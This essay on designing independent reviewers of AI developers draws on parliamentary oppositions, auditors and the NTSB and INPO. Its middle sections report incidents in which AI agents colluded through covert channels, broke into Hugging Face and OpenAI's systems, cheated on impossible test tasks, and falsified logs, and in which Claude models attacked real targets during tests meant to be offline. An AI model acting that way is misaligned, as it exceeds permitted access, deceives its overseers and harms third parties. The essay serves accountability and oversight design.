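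Louwerse and van Well tracked parliamentary opposition in Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom from 1945 to 2020. In Canada and Denmark, opposition votes against government bills became more common until the 1980s and then slightly less common. Britain changed in the same direction, but barely. Opposition MPs vote against far more bills in Britain and Canada than in the other two countries, partly because the British and Canadian parliaments tend to hold recorded votes only on contentious bills. By a count of positive and negative words, speeches by British and Canadian opposition MPs have become more negative over the decades, while those by government MPs have become less negative. An opposition can therefore become more negative in its speeches while voting against slightly fewer bills.

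In a study of the same four countries, van Well examined 76,243 decisions by opposition parties on 14,148 bills. Parties were less likely to support a bill when their manifesto was further from the government's in that policy area, but the effect was small, averaging 1.3 percentage points per standard deviation of distance. Manifestos are a crude measure of what a party thinks of a particular bill, so the effect of real disagreement may be larger. In *Why opposition parties sometimes help governments pass laws*, published in The Loop, van Well explains the parties' decisions as a balance between the goals of winning votes, entering government and influencing policy.

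Two of those goals often give parties a reason to object whatever the merits of the bill. Research that van Well reviews finds that parties which vote against the government more often generally do better at the next election, even though many voters say they dislike obstruction. Parties that keep a minority government in power tend to lose votes. Larger opposition parties and those that have governed before are the most likely to take office and be held to what they said in opposition, yet a study of 16 parliaments found that they opposed the government more than others did.

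How the prospect of governing affects opposition parties depends on how a country changes its government. Louwerse, Otjes and colleagues (2016), in *Research from Sweden and the Netherlands shows that bloc politics leads to a greater degree of adversity in legislatures*, compared Sweden, where two blocs traditionally replaced each other in government, with the Netherlands, where parties that oppose each other may later govern together. Swedish parties were more adversarial. In the Netherlands, parties that had been in government became less oppositional over the last 20 years of Louwerse and van Well's data, while permanent outsiders became more so. The prospect of governing seems to restrain parties that will need their opponents' help and to make parties that hope to replace their opponents outright more adversarial.

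The political scientist Frances Lee argues much the same about the United States in *Insecure Majorities* (2016). Democrats controlled the House of Representatives for 40 years until 1994. For most of that time Republicans had little hope of a majority, and many bargained with Democrats to improve bills. Since 1980, control of Congress has been in doubt at most elections. A minority party that might win the next election gains by making the majority look incompetent and loses by helping it succeed. Both parties have therefore put more effort into publicity and votes meant to embarrass the other side.

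Democrats and Republicans also moved apart ideologically over those decades, which could explain much of the conflict. Lee's evidence on the debt limit is harder to explain that way. Congress periodically has to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing, and members of both parties have tended to vote for an increase when their own side was in power and against it when it was not. Neither their ideology nor the case for paying the government's bills had changed in between, so this was reflexive criticism from people who had recently been responsible for governing.

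These studies count votes and words but don't assess whether the criticisms were correct, so an opposition that objected to every bill might still have been right about each one. Even so, the findings offer little evidence that the prospect of power makes critics accurate.

### The constructive vote of no confidence

To discipline its opposition, Germany lets the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, remove a chancellor only by electing a successor with a majority of all its members. Article 67 of the constitution sets this rule and requires at least 48 hours between the motion and the vote. The drafters remembered the Weimar Republic, where Nazis and Communists could join to defeat a government even though they would never have formed one together.

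The Bundestag has voted on such a motion only twice. In 1972 Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt, and in 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. Postwar German governments have been far more stable than Weimar's, but the rule probably explains only part of the difference. Formal no-confidence votes had brought down just a few Weimar cabinets, and West Germany also had stronger parties and a growing economy.

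The rule applies only to removing the chancellor. Parties that cannot agree on a successor can still criticise the government and vote down its budget. They can also leave the chancellor in office without a majority. When Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, he stayed in office. To trigger an early election, he had to call a vote of confidence that he expected to lose.

### Five features for a review body

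A review body could copy several of these arrangements. Short money guarantees funding without letting the payer reward a friendly critic. A law could similarly set a reviewer's budget by a formula based on facts settled beforehand, such as the number of frontier models a developer ran in the previous year, and raise the budget with inflation. As with Short money, reviewers would publish audited accounts and could not spend the money on campaigns for or against the company. The scheme would also share Short money's weakness, since whoever wrote the formula could rewrite it after an unwelcome report. Fixing the formula for five years at a time would at least keep one such report from affecting the next year's budget.

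Westminster is a less useful model for access to information. Ministers must not knowingly mislead Parliament, but they can answer a question without revealing much, and the Speaker cannot make them say more. An embedded evaluator probably sees more of a developer than the opposition sees of the government.

The opposition's strongest tool is a motion demanding specific documents. In November 2018 Labour used one of its debating days to demand the full legal advice on Britain's agreement to leave the European Union. The government released only a summary. The Commons found ministers in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and the government published the advice the next day. A reviewer should likewise have a right to see the original document behind any summary, such as Anthropic's summary of its staff survey. Labour won only because the government had no majority of its own, so the reviewer's right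 should not depend on winning a vote.

The right to a public answer is easier to transfer. A developer could be required to send a senior officer to answer the reviewer's questions in public after each risk report. The prime minister's weekly question session is a poor model for this, because the questions come quickly and a clever evasion can look like a success. Written questions with a deadline would suit technical matters better. The reviewer could then use a public hearing to press the company on incomplete answers.

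Protection from dismissal may be the model's most valuable feature. A prime minister cannot sack the Leader of the Opposition or choose a milder one. The post goes to the leader of the largest opposition party in the Commons, and the Speaker decides if there is any doubt. Under this model, a developer would have no say over who reviewed it or for how long. But opposition parties often remove their own leaders, as when Conservative MPs voted out Iain Duncan Smith in 2003. A reviewer would therefore also need protection from her own board and donors, who might want her to be harsher or gentler than the evidence justified.

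The nearest equivalent of the German rule is a duty to offer an alternative. A reviewer who called a company's risk estimate too low would have to publish her own, and if she rejected a threshold, she would have to name one she would accept. Her numbers would be open to the same tests as the company's, which would soon expose a critic who found every number too low.

Reviewers should not be required to propose remedies. A reviewer may find a serious flaw without knowing how to fix it, and readers still need to know about it. A reviewer who designs a safeguard also has a conflict of interest, because she will be judging her own work the next year. Accountants' ethical rules limit when auditors may check work they prepared. If a company adopts a reviewer's design, another team should assess it.

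Waldron's reading of loyalty suggests an addition to these five. A developer could not exclude a reviewer for believing that it should slow down or stop, if she kept its secrets and reported what she found. Without this rule, a company could shut out strict reviewers by calling them enemies.

### Where the comparison breaks

An opposition party that makes a demand of the government risks having to meet it after winning office, which discourages unrealistic demands. A safety reviewer never takes over the company, so she can demand that its monitoring catch 99 per cent of attacks without ever having to build monitoring that does. Evidence from parliaments suggests that losing this discipline matters less than it first appears, because the ambition to govern also leads parties to object to things they would do themselves, and a reviewer who doesn't want to run the company has no reason to make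 it fail.

Former ministers in a shadow cabinet know from experience how a department works and where it hides its problems. A review body can get similar knowledge of developers only by hiring people from them, which creates conflicts of interest.

No electorate chooses between a reviewer such as METR and a company such as Anthropic, either. British voters must get a choice between government and opposition at least every five years, and both sides prepare for it. An AI company's customers care mostly about whether the product works, and its investors care about what it earns.

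Evidence from Brazil suggests that audits can work without punishment by voters if the law backs them up. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited their use of federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2008 that mayors whose audits revealed corruption did worse at the next election, especially where local radio could spread the news. In a later study with Eric Avis, they found that being audited reduced later corruption by 8 per cent. Using a model, they estimated that most of that reduction came from officials' fear of penalties other than losing an election, such as prosecution. For AI, this is a reason to give reviewers' findings legal consequences rather than rely on public opinion to punish a careless developer.

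Only another developer could take over a developer's position. If OpenAI became Anthropic's official opposition, it would have the expertise to understand Anthropic's systems and a strong motive to look for faults. But it would also profit from any delay it caused, and Anthropic would have good reason not to show it anything valuable.

Rivals might also go easy on each other, like the members of an industry-run testing body. Richard Katz and Peter Mair describe something similar in politics, where established parties can come to behave like a cartel, sharing public money and avoiding fights that would hurt them all. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results. The tests produced some useful criticism, but both companies had agreed to them and neither could delay the other's launch.

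### Committee chair or auditor general

The Public Accounts Committee, which William Gladstone set up in 1861, avoids some of these problems because its members do not try to replace the people they question. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, checks the government's accounts and reports on whether it gets value for money. The committee uses those reports to question officials.

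| | Chair of the Public Accounts Committee | Comptroller and Auditor General |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | MPs of all parties, from among opposition MPs | The Commons, on a motion from the prime minister that the committee's chair has agreed to |
| Term | Normally until the next general election | A single term of ten years |
| Source of money | Parliament, including £19,763 a year on top of an MP's salary | Parliament, through a commission of MPs |
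| Main power | To question senior officials in public | To see the documents an audit requires |
| What follows | A written government reply, normally within two months | A published report, which the committee may take up |

An opposition MP has no reason to protect ministers, but the election for chair also rewards restraint. MPs from every party can vote, so a candidate who government MPs think would only attack the government is likely to lose. The committee usually has a government majority and tries to agree its reports unanimously, so the chair has to persuade government MPs. A survey published by David McGee in 2002 found that opposition members chaired about two-thirds of public accounts committees in Commonwealth parliaments.

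The auditor general is the closer model for the reviewer. She has a legal right to evidence and does not want the job of anyone she criticises. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove her, and she serves a single ten-year term, so she cannot earn a second one by being agreeable. Parliament introduced this limit in 2011, after Sir John Bourn had held the post for two decades and resigned amid criticism of his travel and hospitality. A reviewer of AI developers might need a shorter term, because the technology changes faster than government accounting, but it should still outlast several launches.

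The National Audit Office also agrees the facts in a report with the department before publishing it. Officials then find it hard to dispute those facts at the committee's hearing, so everyone can concentrate on what went wrong. But a department can use the process to delay or soften a report. METR's exchanges with Anthropic over drafts have similar benefits and risks. Publishing the points the company disputed, with the reviewer's answers, would keep most of the benefit and make any softening easier to see.

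An AI reviewer should not copy one limit on Britain's auditor general, who may not by law question the merits of the government's policy objectives. She may report that a weapons programme wasted money, but not that the country should do without the weapon. The limit is reasonable when elected ministers set the policy. A developer has no such mandate for its choice of how much risk to accept, and a reviewer who had to take that choice as given could do only a compliance review. An AI auditor could accept the same limit only if a legislature had first decided how much risk was acceptable.

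A safety reviewer would also need someone with a committee chair's power to call witnesses. METR can publish a finding, but it cannot summon anyone to explain it. A legislative committee could take up each review of a frontier developer, question the officer who signed the risk report, and require a written reply that accepts or rejects every recommendation and gives a date for carrying out each of those accepted.

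Most of the leading developers are American, and in Congress the majority party chairs the committees, so copying the British rule would require a change of practice. The rule would also address the wrong conflict of interest, because the committee would be examining a company whose support both parties might want. The chair would need to have no reason to protect the developer, which would rule out any member whose campaign its money had helped fund.

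## Accident investigators and peer inspectors

Britain's auditor general examines a department whether or not anything has gone wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates after a crash, trying to find the cause so that others can prevent the next one. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sends engineers from one company to inspect another's reactors. The NTSB and INPO criticise people without wanting to replace them, and neither has the legal power to order changes.

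### How the safety board works

Congress set up the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. A 1974 law made it fully independent because the department also regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, so investigators may have to blame the department for an accident. The NTSB's five members serve fixed terms, although President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman in 2025 before his term ended. Similarly, a government body that tests AI models should not also investigate AI incidents, because its own tests may be at fault. One of the incidents of summer 2026 happened during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

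An airline must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recorders until the board takes custody of them. Investigators may enter the site, test the parts and inspect any relevant record. They can subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. The airline therefore can't decide whether there will be an investigation, which days it covers or which evidence counts.

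These powers do not help if nobody kept a record. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, Boeing told the board it could find no record of the factory work on that panel.

With about 400 staff, the board can't employ an expert on every engine and signalling system, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join as "parties". Their engineers gather facts in groups led by the board's investigators. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information without permission. They can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. The board removed Tesla as a party in 2018 for publishing details of a crash investigation, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to evidence for a similar breach. A RAND study published in 2000 found a more basic problem with the system: companies expecting lawsuits have reason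 to steer the investigators who depend on their help.

The board does not assign liability, and courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can admit its investigators' factual findings. A company therefore has less to lose from the board's conclusions. The board keeps cockpit sound recordings secret but releases a transcript of the relevant parts. It can disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections.

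The NTSB cannot give orders, but it reports that recipients have adopted over 80 per cent of its more than 15,000 recommendations. That figure overstates its influence, because the board itself decides which responses are acceptable, may avoid asking for what it knows it cannot get, and counts recommendations adopted after decades. In 1970 it first called for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. By the board's count, more than 300 people had died in accidents the systems could have prevented. Many of the board's recommendations also go to regulators who can turn them into binding rules, and AI has few such regulators.

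### METR's questions about root causes

METR proposed something similar for AI on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an AI agent seriously violates its developer's or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. They would ask:

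- which models took part, in what conditions and with which safeguards running
- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident
- whether it tried to deceive people, or colluded with other copies or models
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether it emerged suddenly
- whether the company's planned remedy would deal with the cause

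The investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. They would also need to run the models themselves, which would let them repeat the same situation many times, as crash investigators cannot. Ideally, they could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

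### Six days at OpenAI

The first large test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on security tasks found unintended ways to communicate, and many of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. They published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

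They had agreed on seven questions. Six came from METR's framework and covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the company's safeguards, its remedies and everything after 13 July, including an intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

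OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check whether these were enough, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the author of each. They concluded that the agents in their sample had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Any reviewer who depends on a company for data could run a similar check.

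About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack. The test had contributed to the attack, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be broken into in the way the instructions required, so agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI can remove the impossible tasks, but their presence doesn't explain why the agents went on to attack another company. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. If they are right, the excluded question about training was the most important one.

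The investigators could not have answered it because they could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but a crash investigator in the same position would have the flight recordings and no right to examine the engine.

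The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, the same model that ran most of the remaining 5 per cent of the agents. Its analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in it but could not rule them out. A second reading by another company's model would have been a useful check.

METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private report. OpenAI's comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

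Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement in drafting and negotiating it, although they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't face that pressure, because an airline cannot refuse the next investigation. This is probably the best argument for giving AI investigators a legal right of entry.

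flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post about METR's plans to hire a forensic investigator, is harsher. It compares the job to that of a Boeing lobbyist wearing an NTSB badge. It objects that OpenAI chose the dates, assembled the data, provided the desk and the credits, and could redact the result, so policymakers could not test the resulting claim themselves. These facts are right, and Wijk and colleagues had disclosed them. The comparison with a lobbyist is unfair, because METR was not paid to speak for OpenAI and published findings that embarrassed the company. The NTSB also depends on companies for data and engineers, but it decides what it needs and can compel them to supply it.

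For now, Congress comes closest to being an investigator with such powers. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the same subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A committee can subpoena documents that METR never saw, but it would need specialists to interpret them.

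### Eight weeks at Anthropic

METR's next investigation has wider terms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins by Claude models. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period and question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

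The investigation was useful before it began, because Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR in August. The break-in was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. For the September assessment, its researchers reran the models from various points in the incidents and altered the evidence the models saw. They concluded that the models had acted recklessly and, in the worst case, had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it continued in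 most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. OpenAI's investigators could not run such experiments on the main model in their case.

Anthropic's own researchers could not identify a single root cause in training. METR may do better, but it had only eight weeks to study the question. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, although the list is incomplete and omits the August report on OpenAI.

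Publishing the cause of an agent's misbehaviour may be harder than finding it, because the cause may lie in the training data and methods, which developers guard most closely. Redactions like those in METR's November assessment of Anthropic could remove the main finding from a report on root causes, and other developers would then not learn which training methods to avoid. Cotra's argument for publishing evidence is particularly strong here, and the NTSB's power to disclose a trade secret when safety requires it would be a good model.

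### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of about 20 INPO employees and experienced staff on loan from other utilities spends two weeks at each plant. They watch crews at work, read maintenance records and question managers. INPO then gives the chief executive a confidential report and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

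In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's president then showed the chief executives each plant's score at an annual meeting. Those with low ratings were embarrassed in front of peers who understood what the ratings meant. They also faced financial pressure, because the utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when it set premiums. The utilities owned that insurer together and would all share the cost of a bad accident.

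The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In January 1988 INPO's president told the company's directors in a letter that its management had to change, and the company's president and chief executive soon left. Few regulators could have removed them so quickly, but INPO did so only after the NRC had closed the plant.

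### Did the inspections make plants safer?

American nuclear reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power, and since the early 2000s they have produced about 90 per cent. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s.

Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no uninspected plants for comparison. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning and stationed inspectors at the plants, and operators gained experience. Later, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that reactors' operating performance rose by about 10 per cent when states opened electricity markets to competition and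 companies bought up plants.

The number of shutdowns is also an imperfect measure of catastrophic risk. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed the damage as it developed over several years.

Rees himself thought that INPO depended on the NRC. A utility that ignored its peers knew that the NRC, which could close its plant, might step in next. INPO's record therefore supports peer inspection backed by a strong regulator, but provides little evidence of how peer inspection would work alone.

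### Secrecy, candour and consequences

| | NTSB | INPO | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it looks | After an accident | About every two years | After an incident |
| Why the company lets it in | The law requires it | Peers, the insurer and the regulator expect it | The company chose to |
| What the public sees | The full report and much of the evidence | Almost nothing | A report with the company's redactions |
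| What encourages candour | Courts cannot use the report in damages suits | Outsiders do not see the findings | The company's goodwill |
| What follows | Recommendations, most of them adopted | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible action by the regulator | Nothing the company is obliged to do |

INPO's defenders argue that people admit mistakes more freely when the public cannot read what they said. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 1992 and allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. But confidentiality also prevents people living near a reactor from finding out whether INPO has given it the worst rating in the country.

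As with bank examiners' findings, that secrecy is tolerable only because the people who see the ratings can act on them. No insurer or regulator is prepared to act on a confidential rating from METR.

The NTSB gets candour with much less secrecy by keeping a few sensitive things private and its conclusions out of damages suits. Congress could give AI investigators' reports the same protection. Unlike the shield in California's failed SB 813, this would preserve an injured person's claim, which she could still prove with other evidence.

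### What AI developers share with utilities

Rees's title describes the condition that made INPO possible. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Owners also share the financial risk. Under American law, if an accident's damages exceed the responsible plant's own insurance, every owner can owe up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe more than $1.6 billion for another company's accident, so it has a strong reason to want other companies' plants inspected.

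An accident at one AI developer affects the others to some extent. Anthropic searched its own logs because of OpenAI's incident, and the Senate subcommittee asked about AI agents in general. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing a stage of training to improve safety after the summer's incidents. But developers do not share each other's legal bills, and a rival may gain from an accident if worried customers switch to its product. A law that charged all frontier developers part of the cost of any one company's catastrophe would bring their position closer to that of the utilities. Ordinary liability insurance would not.

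Nuclear utilities and frontier AI developers differ most in how they compete. In 1979 most utilities were local monopolies, so an engineer from Georgia could show a plant in Pennsylvania how to run its pumps without helping a competitor. AI developers compete directly, so an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn what Anthropic most wants to hide.

Competition does not always undermine safety. About half of American reactors later passed to companies that sold power on open markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety at those reactors did not get worse and by some measures improved. But INPO and the NRC were already well established by then. A reactor also earns money only while it is running, so preventing unplanned shutdowns is safer and more profitable, whereas an AI developer can often earn more by launching early.

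The offshore oil industry is a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a body like INPO for drilling. It warned that oil companies compete more than utilities do and guard their technology, and it said the industry's main lobbying group should not run the new body. The industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety within that group anyway. The Frontier Model Forum would be a similarly convenient but unsuitable host for AI inspectors, because it is the developers' own association.

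Peer inspection of AI could start with work that reveals few trade secrets. Inspectors could check whether test environments are cut off from the internet, how quickly staff notice an intrusion, and whether logs are complete. Logs need particular care because agents sometimes falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found deliberately falsified entries in over 7 per cent of the transcripts they studied, though all these cases were small and easy to spot. In October METR argued that companies should protect their tools for observing AI systems as critical security infrastructure.

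The inspectors could also come from companies that are not direct rivals. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about serving as an evaluator, and Hugging Face's engineers know what it is like to detect such an intrusion as the target. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests that were supposed to be offline. An inspector who had asked in January for proof that the tests were offline might have prevented the later three, and would not have needed to see anything about how Claude was trained.
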